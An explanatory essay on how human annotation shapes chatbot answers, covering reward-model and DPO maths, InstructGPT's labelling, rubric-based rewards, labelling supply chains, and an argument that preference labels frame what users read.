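# Labelling power: how human annotation of training data shapes what AI systems say, and who controls it

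## How human labels enter an AI system

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching judgments to data so that a computer system can learn from them. A label can be a category such as "spam", a rating, a written answer, or a choice between two answers. The people who produce labels are called annotators. They usually follow a guideline, a set of written instructions about which label is correct. Many find work through a labelling firm, such as Scale AI or Surge AI, which recruits and manages annotators for a requester, the organisation that orders and uses the labels. For a chatbot, the requester is normally the company that develops it.

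People labelled data for AI systems before chatbots existed. The software in a self-driving car, for example, can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist because people marked both in many photographs. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course that applies survey research methods to AI, separates this kind of annotation, which tends to be objective, from human feedback, which tends to be subjective. People giving feedback judge whether a text is harmful, or which of two responses is better, and chatbots need both annotation and feedback.

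A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* divides training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict raw text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from labelled examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers and receives scores for them. People wrote the pretraining text and developers selected it, but annotators do most of their work for the two later stages.

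Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How much paracetamol is too much?" The user might be a parent with a feverish child or someone thinking of self-harm. Annotators affect the reply at several points, nearly all of them long before the user asks the question.

### Category labels and written answers

The question may first go through a classifier, a model (often a small one) that learned to sort text into categories from messages annotators had already sorted. The service may block the question or add a helpline number if annotators labelled similar ones "self-harm", but it lets the question through unchanged if they labelled them "health information". Developers also run classifiers on the chatbot's draft answers and on pretraining text they may want to discard.

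Defining the categories that annotators apply is difficult. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), annotators at first marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower yes/no labels for violent content, harmful advice, failure to discourage self-harm, opinions and moral judgments. They used these labels to evaluate models, not to build a filter, but anyone building a filter faces the same problem of definition. The layout of the labelling screen also affects the labels. In an experiment described by Eckman and colleagues, the share of items that annotators marked as offensive ranged from 52 to 59 per cent across five screen designs,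 and the share they marked as hate speech ranged from 27 to 34 per cent.

After the classifier, the question reaches the language model. A model that has only been pretrained answers questions poorly, because in ordinary text a question isn't always followed by an answer. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the pretrained model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story prompts. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this problem by having annotators write the answer they would want to see. Training then raises the probability of each word in that answer, given the words before it.

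Much of fine-tuning is selecting which parts of what a model has learned show up in its answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Annotators make similar choices when they answer the paracetamol question. One might open with the daily limit, while another might first ask whether anyone has already swallowed too many tablets. Both answers can be accurate, and the model will tend to open its own answers the way the examples do.

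### Preference comparisons and the reward model

Writing good answers takes time, and people often find it easier to compare answers than to write them. So developers have the model generate two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators choose the best one. Each choice is called a preference comparison. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

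The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1.

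Nobody can observe the scores, so the reward model has to estimate them. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, changing the last layer so that the output is a single number. For each comparison in the data, the reward model scores the answer that the annotator chose and the one that the annotator rejected. Training then adjusts its parameters to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

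−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the annotator's preferred answer far above the other, and it grows without limit as the model scores the other answer further above the preferred one. After training on thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

This process loses some information. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. A comparison between two bad answers therefore shows which one was preferred, but not that both were bad. The scores also hide disagreement between annotators. If half of them strongly favour the paracetamol answer that leads with the dose, and the other half strongly favour the one that leads with a helpline, the reward model fits best by giving the two answers equal scores, just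 as it would if every annotator had been indifferent.

### From scores to answers

In the next step the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well, while penalising it for drifting from where it started. The penalty is a measure of distance between two probability distributions (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and a number β, beta, sets its weight. Training seeks the highest value of the average reward minus β times the divergence. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known exact solution to this problem:

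π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. The left side is the probability that the trained model gives that answer. On the right, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the original model gave it, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The formula multiplies the original probability by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescales the result. A large β keeps the multiplier near one, so the model stays close to the original. With a small β, even a slightly higher reward can make an answer more likely than one the original model favoured.

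For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) is the odds that an annotator prefers A to B. Training therefore multiplies the original model's odds of giving A rather than B by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. When β is below 1, the trained model favours the majority's choice more heavily than the annotators did. An answer that had zero probability in the original model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so preference labels only redistribute probability among answers the model could already give.

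Real training only approximates this solution. The language model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and training then adjusts the language model slightly. The reward model makes errors throughout, which is another reason for the penalty. It keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the solution to express the reward as β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, and puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can then train the language model directly on the same human-labelled comparisons as before, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

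### InstructGPT, the early template

OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper in March 2022, some months before it released ChatGPT. *Feeding the machine*, a history of the labelling industry, attributes ChatGPT's humanlike fluency to the same training approach. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, choosing them by testing how well they recognised and handled sensitive material. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, and the reward model used about 33,000 prompts with ranked answers. Reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who therefore partly determined what was labelled.

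Annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the data can be collected cheaply, but all the comparisons from one sitting reflect the same person's taste. Most comparisons had only one annotator, to keep costs down. For those items, a single contractor's choice became the label, without a majority vote or any other aggregation rule.

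The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, reached 77.3 per cent. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with one another about 72 per cent of the time. Taking the most common label from three annotators raised the annotators' agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, so some of the disagreement is carelessness that a vote can average out. The researchers agreed among themselves on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons, 80 per cent of the easiest, and 95 per cent of those they had discussed. The 95 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because people who discuss a case may be correcting mistakes or may be settling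 on a convention.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the reward model had merely memorised the habits of particular annotators. They split the annotators into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 to 69.6 per cent. This is decent evidence that the groups shared preferences, but they also had the same recruiters and the same guideline. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment for which Scale AI collected the labels, had already warned of a related problem. If the people who trained a model also grade it, good grades show that the model fits their judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what matters.

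The guideline for annotators also affected how InstructGPT answered. The researchers told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They also asked annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect that this is partly why the model hedged on easy questions. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome.

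### Labelling in 2026: rubrics, experts and model judges

General-purpose annotators remain numerous, but a good deal of the money now goes to specialists. As *Feeding the machine* points out, judging medical advice takes medical training, and as chatbots improve, fewer people can spot their mistakes. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $130 per contractor per day. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that lawyers, bankers, programmers and other professionals can earn $150 an hour or more.

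Many of these specialists write rubrics. A rubric is a scoring guide for one particular prompt, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens the job to designing a bar exam for lawyers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, set out how a rubric can replace the reward model. Each rubric is a list of yes/no criteria with weights. A model judge, meaning an AI model that produces labels in place of a person, checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is

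(sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets) / (sum of all the weights)

In their experiments, a rubric had 7 to 20 items. An "essential" item had a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7, an "optional" one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. For the paracetamol question, "states the maximum daily dose for an adult" might be essential and "asks whether anyone has already exceeded it" important, or the other way round. The model being trained produces 16 answers to each prompt, the judge scores them all, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Where a problem has one checkable answer, as in much of mathematics, the rubric has a single criterion, which is whether the model's answer matches it. The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. This version did best in their tests, but it doesn't show how much each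 criterion counted.

Human experts need not write the criteria themselves. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on different kinds of rubric and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that come with physicians' own rubrics. The model scored 34.8 per cent when trained with human-written rubrics, 35.9 per cent with rubrics that a language model wrote using a reference answer, and 32.0 per cent with rubrics written without one. Experts can apparently supply the reference answer instead of the rubric without much loss, but the score falls when they supply neither. These differences are small and come from one benchmark. The researchers also used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, as judge in training and in their main evaluations, so the scores may partly reflect how well each trained model suited that judge.

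Rubrics also help train agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software. When an agent spends an hour on a financial analysis, a single pass or fail at the end provides very little information for training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses specialists' rubrics to provide more detailed feedback. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters were trained on expert-written criteria for following complex instructions, and the gains carried over to agent tasks that were new to them. Labelling firms also have professionals build the tasks, including the emails and spreadsheets of an invented company.

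Model judges now do much of the repetitive scoring. Some labels come from pre-labelling, in which a model proposes a label and an annotator confirms or corrects it. This is faster and cheaper, but Eckman and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the machine suggests. They add that language models have some of the same biases as human labellers, including a preference for whichever option comes first.

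### The chain from requester to reviewer

Several organisations usually stand between the developer who wants a label and the person who supplies it. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper investigation of one such chain. Google contracts with GlobalLogic, which belongs to the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, and GlobalLogic engages thousands of workers to rate and moderate the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini and its AI search summaries. One worker had ten minutes for each task. Scale AI reaches many annotators through Outlier, a platform it owns, where according to Nieman Lab they label data, write test prompts and grade answers for accuracy and grammar.

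Annotators receive instructions from further up the chain and send labels back. *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter's account, describes the work at the bottom of that chain. The writer's first task was to read a real user's conversation with a chatbot, consult a "bible" that dictated how the chatbot should respond, give a grade from 1 to 5 and justify it in writing. On later projects, according to the Longreads excerpt, the writer typed rubrics into a shared table and queued on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

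Reviewers then approve, correct or reject what annotators submit. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform where other mathematicians must approve every mathematics problem and its answer before it counts. Half of the assigned tasks are these reviews, which pay $25 an hour rather than the advertised $50. Mathematicians who write a problem earn nothing if the model solves it quickly, so the data that reaches the developer is skewed towards problems that are hard for the model.

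Some chains are shorter. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes one journalist who worked directly for the developer xAI, correcting invented facts about politics or crime in the output of its chatbot Grok. Another, at a small German company, wrote the rules an AI tool was to follow when turning press releases into news articles, so the requester's guideline was largely her own work.

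More often, annotators receive the guideline ready-made. According to Eckman and colleagues, the common practice is to send annotators a PDF of instructions, start production immediately and check quality afterwards, with no way for annotators to ask questions. They recommend letting annotators flag ambiguities early, revising the instructions as problems emerge, and requiring everyone to pass a "gold set" before starting, which is a batch of items whose correct labels someone has already decided. Annotators who keep disagreeing with the gold labels never get to work on the real tasks.

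## What it means to say that labelling is framing

The correct labels for a gold set are easy to choose when the items are photographs of cyclists. When two candidate answers are both accurate, choosing the better one means deciding what to emphasise, which media researchers call framing. In the best-known definition, from *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that it involves "selection and salience". A writer picks out parts of a subject and makes them stand out, which steers the audience towards one reading of it. That reading may include a definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgment or a recommended remedy, but it need not include all four.

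In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and presented US support for the other side as the solution. Entman uses "salience" to mean how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. Writers make information more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to familiar symbols. Omissions matter as much, because readers who see only one interpretation have little to compare it with.

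Entman also describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the options by lives saved, 72 per cent of people chose the certain one. When they described the same options just as accurately by deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die", only 22 per cent chose it.

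### Where labels frame

Journalists frame a text as they write it, whereas annotators mostly frame texts that a model will write later. The media researcher de Vreese, in *News framing*, distinguishes frame-building, the process by which frames emerge, from frame-setting, in which a frame interacts with what the audience already thinks. Labelling is part of frame-building, and it involves choosing which categories exist, which cases go into each, and which answer counts as better.

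If the only categories for the paracetamol question are "self-harm" and "health information", annotators can't mark the message as an urgent one from a parent whose child has swallowed tablets, and a classifier that learns from their labels can't treat it as one. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* they describe the work as framing data to fit categories. They argue that every classification favours one reading of the world over others. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that when the categories describe people, annotation also risks fixing in place social categories that keep changing.

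The guideline then has to specify how to label unclear cases. One guideline might put every question about overdose thresholds under self-harm, while another might include only those that mention distress. Entman quotes the political scientist Murray Edelman, who thought the character of a phenomenon changes with what people display, what they repress and especially "how observations are classified".

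When annotators choose between answers, they also choose what to emphasize. Given a question about a medicine's dosage, an answer that leads with the daily limit treats it as a request for information, while one that first asks about an overdose treats it as a possible emergency. In Entman's terms, the two answers define the problem differently.

### Beijing and the red light

All three choices appear in one example from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) for annotating the data that trains generative AI. The final version, which the government issued in April 2025, may differ.

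In an appendix, the drafters illustrate a preference comparison with a user who is going to travel to Beijing and asks about the city. The preferred answer runs to about 240 words in English translation. It gives the city's location and role as capital, lists Tiananmen Square, the Forbidden City, the Summer Palace and the Great Wall at Badaling, then covers the business district, the gardens and Peking opera. It praises "the excellence of Chinese traditional culture" and ends by recommending Beijing as a perfect destination. The rejected answer, which has 25 words, describes Beijing as the capital and one of the country's most important cities, vibrant, charming and worth a visit.

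Both answers praise the city, but the long one selects much more. It mentions the Old Summer Palace for its elegant gardens, although British and French troops burned the palace in 1860 and much of it is still in ruins. It describes Tiananmen Square as a witness to thousands of years of history but doesn't mention the army's crackdown on protesters in 1989. It also leaves out crowds, prices and winter smog, which a traveller might want to know about. In Entman's terms, it offers an evaluation and a recommendation but no problem or cause.

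There is an innocent explanation for the preference. The long answer names places to visit and the short one names none, so a traveller learns more from it. The drafters ask reviewers to check that answers are useful, and they list verbosity as a flaw, so they were presumably not rewarding length for its own sake. The difficulty is that a reward model never receives the reason. A simplified version shows why this matters. Suppose the reward model scores an answer by adding up its features, such as length, number of sights and amount of praise, each multiplied by a weight. Let Δ be the amount of one feature in the chosen answer minus the amount in the rejected one. With the loss function from the Bradley-Terry model, a single training step changes that feature's weight by

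η × (1 − p) × Δ

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the reward model already gives to the annotator's choice. The chosen Beijing answer is longer, names more sights and contains more praise, so all three weights go up together. Neither answer mentions crowds or prices, so Δ is zero for those features and their weights stay where they were. Real reward models learn their own features, but they face the same problem. One comparison can't separate the qualities that differ between two answers, and it can't directly reward a quality that both lack.

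Annotators' choices mix these qualities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people who had first stated what they valued in an answer. Features the survey had not asked about, including length and formatting, were associated with ratings at least as strongly as the researchers' text measures of the stated values were. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen answers were slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone, but neither feature alone could predict the choice. To find out what annotators reward in the Beijing pair, one would need a third answer of the same length, with the same sights, that also mentioned the queues and the smog. If annotators following the guideline still preferred the admiring version, the praise would explain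 their choice.

In the drafters' other preference pair, a user asks how to run a red light safely. The preferred answer explains that this is illegal and dangerous, and that the driver should wait for green. The rejected answer says that running the light saves time, and advises the driver to avoid surveillance cameras and leave quickly when no other vehicles are near.

Entman's definition fits the red-light pair better than the Beijing pair, because the preferred answer about the red light defines a problem, passes judgment and recommends a remedy. It also leaves things out, such as what to do at a light that is stuck on red. But few people would object to the preference, so calling a label a frame isn't in itself a criticism.

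An outsider could check the reason for the preference more easily in the red-light pair than in the Beijing pair. Anyone can look up accident figures to see whether running red lights causes collisions, but no comparable figures show that praise of Chinese culture serves a traveller better than a warning about queues. The drafters also classify the red-light pair as safety annotation, where annotators expect to judge what a model should or shouldn't tell people. They classify the Beijing pair as "functional", meaning that it teaches the model to complete tasks. An annotator could therefore learn the admiring tone as part of answering well, although the same draft treats harm to the state's image as a risk that functional data must not contain.

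### Other causes of a slanted answer

Framing by labels is only one of many possible causes of a slanted answer. Random error is probably the easiest to separate from it. If one annotator clicks the wrong button, the next probably won't, so over many labels such mistakes largely cancel out. But hiring more people to follow a slanted guideline only makes the slant more consistent.

Some inconsistency, however, is systematic. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, formed preferences on the spot from cues around them, or understood the same question differently. Beck found that hate-speech annotators became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. A majority vote wouldn't remove that drift if everyone saw the statements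 in the same order.

Annotator bias depends on who does the labelling. Beck also found that labels varied with the annotator's first language. Replacing the annotators changes this bias but leaves any slant in the guideline. The two can still produce the same result. If the guideline doesn't cover a point and most annotators share a background, their habits determine which reading the labels reflect. Miceli and colleagues think researchers have looked too much at annotators' subjectivity and too little at the categories that clients impose on them.

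Choosing pretraining text is also a form of selection. A model trained on many brochures about Beijing and few complaints from residents may well sound like the draft's preferred answer before anyone labels anything. But choosing a text for pretraining doesn't rank it against an alternative answer to the same question. The model learns to predict the whole text, including the parts a developer might dislike.

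A system prompt is instructions that a chatbot's operator adds to the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The operator can use it to tell the model to praise Beijing, without any retraining. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) notes that such prompts sometimes leak or are extracted by users, whereas preference training leaves no text to find. The operator can also adjust the model's word probabilities directly as it answers. Camargo applies Entman's idea to this kind of steering. In answers about regulation, an operator could make consumer protection more prominent and compliance costs less prominent, without adding a false statement or making either subject impossible to mention.

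Camargo also proves that an observer can't identify the source of a slant from the answers alone. Let P(w) be the model's probability for the next word w, and let Q(w) be the probability that the operator wants, where Q is zero wherever P is zero. If the operator adds log(Q(w) / P(w)) to the model's raw score for each word, the new probability is

P(w) × exp(log(Q(w) / P(w))) = Q(w)

A second company could train a model that produces Q without any adjustment, and users would see the same behaviour from both. Showing that the labels caused a slant therefore requires evidence beyond the answers, such as the guideline, the labelled data or a comparison of the model before and after training on that data.

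Propaganda differs from framing because it requires an intent to spread a view. A propagandist may use framing, lies or a repeated slogan. Labels can serve that purpose, but an annotator who likes cheerful answers also frames the model's output without trying to persuade anyone.

### Recording many views or enforcing one

How much annotators' opinions affect the labels depends on what the requester asks them to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, so the data works like a detailed survey and would suit a researcher studying attitudes to hate speech. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply the one view set out in the requester's guideline, whether or not they agree with it. This would suit a social media company that needs a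 model to enforce its content policy.

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked the descriptive group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used a detailed guideline to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

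| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The descriptive group's figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 67 per cent, so 73.9 per cent is a weak result. The control group did no better, and it disagreed about much the same posts. With the detailed guideline, most of the disagreement disappeared. People asked to apply a standard apparently fall back on their own views unless the requester spells it out.

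High agreement shows that annotators followed the guideline, but not that the guideline was right. Twenty people can consistently apply a bad definition of hate speech. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in written guidelines because other people can read and dispute them, at least where the requester publishes them. They add that no guideline covers every case, so annotators still have to use some personal judgment.

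Descriptive labelling also frames, though less. The people who gave their personal feelings about the 200 posts still had only two categories to choose from, and the researchers had picked the posts from a collection about hate speech. If a developer later takes a majority vote, the minority's views disappear from the training data. Röttger and colleagues think this contradicts the purpose of collecting descriptive labels.

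Chatbot developers have often mixed the two approaches. An Anthropic team mostly let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but discussed hard cases with them in an online channel. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the InstructGPT researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning their own as the study's designers. They wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases, which is close to prescriptive labelling. But in those instructions they asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers without making clear whose idea of harm counted. Coyne suspects that some annotators who receive such instructions follow the company's view, while others follow the public's or their own. If so, the labels contain several frames, and it is hard to tell which one the model learned.

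### The argument and three objections

The case for calling labelling a form of framing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Labels select. They mark some categories, cases and answers as correct and pass over others.
2. Models learn the selection.
3. Users meet the selection as the model's own voice, with no sign of the labels behind it.
4. Therefore, labelling frames what users read.

The Beijing pair illustrates the first premise. For the second, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models and 2,500 comparisons from the data that had trained them. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in a single feature and compared the reward models' choices with those of human judges. On jargon, the models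 disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. After the researchers retrained reward models with extra comparisons in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost, the gap between how often models and people favoured such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, averaged over five features.

Changing the labels therefore changed what the reward models rewarded, as the second premise requires. The jargon result complicates this, because a model may exaggerate a preference that annotators barely had. Reward models also influence the chatbot only indirectly, and how much of a label's effect reaches the user has to be measured.

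The third premise is true of most conversations. A user who asks about Beijing sees one fluent answer, without the rejected ones. Even the developer may struggle to work out why a label was chosen because, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, annotators don't usually record which part of the guideline they relied on. But Entman warns that a frame in a text may not influence its readers. Someone who lives in Beijing will remember other facts, and any user can ask about the drawbacks. The premise therefore supports a stronger claim about what users read than about what they come to believe.

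**Some labels are simply true.** If an annotator marks 17 as a prime number, the label doesn't favour one reasonable view over another. A model can learn from it without misleading users who never see the label. Coyne treats such labels as evidence about a fact and argues that requesters should choose annotators for them by knowledge. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers in *The Consensus Trap* and argue that "ground truth", the set of labels that developers treat as correct, is made by people through a series of choices. But they looked for papers about selecting annotators and handling disagreement, so their sample leans towards tasks on which people disagree and can't show that labels for arithmetic are contestable.

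The objection succeeds for labels like these, so the first premise needs to be narrowed to exclude them. But it doesn't apply to the Beijing pair. Most of the factual statements in the two answers may well be true, as both descriptions of the disease programmes were. The annotator ranks one selection of statements above another, and can't settle that ranking by checking whether the statements are true.

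A history teacher with thirty lessons leaves out most of history, and pupils learn what remains. If framing means only this kind of selection, we learn very little by calling labelling a form of framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar have a similar worry about framing research. In *The end of framing as we know it*, they urge scholars to abandon the general term because its meaning has spread into neighbouring concepts. They separate equivalence framing, which presents logically equivalent information in different ways, from emphasis framing, which changes the content. The disease experiment is an example of equivalence framing, and the Beijing pair is an example of emphasis framing. The experiment's striking numbers therefore don't carry over to the Beijing pair, where a reader might prefer the longer answer because it contains more information.

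This objection is compatible with the first two premises, since teachers also select and pupils also learn. Labelling differs from teaching on the third premise. Pupils know who is teaching them, can often see the textbook and will have other teachers, whereas a chatbot's users don't see the guideline, and a single set of labels can affect the answers that millions of them receive. This is a difference of degree, because pupils don't see everything that went into the textbook either. The objection does show that "labels frame" is too general to be very useful by itself. A useful claim has to name both the favoured reading and a reasonable alternative to it. For Beijing, an obvious alternative is an equally detailed answer that includes some drawbacks, but for the red light it is hard to think of one that many people would defend.

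Entman's definition of framing doesn't require intent. He writes that communicators make "conscious or unconscious framing judgments", and he observes that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still give readers a one-sided picture. Some media scholars use a stricter definition that covers only deliberate choices. SAMR's drafters may have wanted only to show annotators that a detailed answer is better than a thin one, in which case they framed nothing by that definition. But labels can select without a plan, and users see the same answer whatever the annotators or drafters intended. Reward models score jargon too highly, which suggests that training can strengthen a tendency nobody chose.

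Intent matters more for blame. A requester who deliberately writes a slant into a guideline bears a responsibility for it that an annotator with an unnoticed taste for cheerful prose does not. Intent also affects whether a slant is likely to be corrected, because a requester who wants it has no reason to test for it. An accidental slant might disappear once someone tests for it and adds corrective comparisons, as Bharadwaj and colleagues partly managed to do.

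## How much labels change what a model says

We can return to the Beijing question and add the comparison that the Chinese drafters left out. Answer A is their admiring description of the city. Answer B is just as detailed but also mentions the queues and the winter smog. Suppose the starting model gives either answer equally often, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer A.

The Bradley-Terry model turns that 60–40 split into a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405. If β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1, a common value, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58. When the trained model gives one of the two answers, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time and B, which 40 per cent of annotators preferred, about 2 per cent of the time.

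Now suppose the developer adds a line to the guideline asking annotators to reward practical warnings, and the split shifts from 60/40 to 40/60. The reward gap changes sign, and the model gives answer A only about 2 per cent of the time. Nearly every user now gets a different answer because one annotator in five chose differently.

The table gives the trained model's share of A for other splits and other values of β, again starting from an indifferent model.

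| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

### Where real training departs from the example

The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the 60/40 split exactly. In practice, the reward model uses the same parameters to score answers to thousands of prompts, so its scores for the Beijing pair also depend on what annotators chose for other prompts. If they preferred warnings in answers about medicines and hiking trails, B's score may be higher than its own votes alone would make it.

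It also assumes that the developer collects enough votes to see the split. OpenAI's InstructGPT team had only one annotator for most comparisons, and a single vote can't show disagreement. With one vote, the loss for that pair alone keeps falling as the gap grows, instead of reaching a minimum at 0.405. Only the other pairs and the point at which training stops limit the gap. Using a majority vote also exaggerates the annotators' preference before training begins. If three annotators judge each of many similar pairs, and each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A, the majority chooses A in about 65 per cent of the pairs.

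Other departures from the theory weaken the effect. Developers usually stop training before the model reaches the theoretical optimum. A chatbot can also give countless answers besides A and B. The formula fixes the ratio between those two, but the model might rarely give either, so the effect on users depends on how common a feature such as the mention of drawbacks becomes across all its answers. Few models start out equally likely to give either answer, and a strong initial lean can outweigh the annotators' votes.

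The 98 per cent is therefore what an ideal procedure would produce, and measuring a real one takes an experiment.

### From a two-to-one vote to near certainty

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ran an experiment in which they knew the annotators' bias because they had created it. They added a signature to each answer in a public dataset, using first names that earlier studies of discrimination had classed as typical of women or men, and of black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on pairs of answers, with four voting on each pair. Their votes depended partly on the quality of the answer and partly on a built-in preference for certain names. The starting model signed with each group of names about equally often.

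When two answers differed only in the name, the one with the black-coded name won about two-thirds of the votes. After direct preference optimisation (DPO) on these votes, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters put 99 per cent of its probability on black-coded names. For woman-coded names the figure rose from 50 to 96 per cent. A Llama model sixteen times as large gave almost the same results. For black-coded names, training turned a two-to-one preference among annotators into odds of about a hundred to one, roughly what the DPO formula predicts for a β of 0.15.

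A signature is unusually easy to learn because it always appears in the same place and has nothing to do with the rest of the answer. Ferrara and colleagues found less uniform results on MultiPref, a collection of 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators. When one answer had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, these annotators chose the longer one roughly 73 per cent of the time. They chose answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points about as often.

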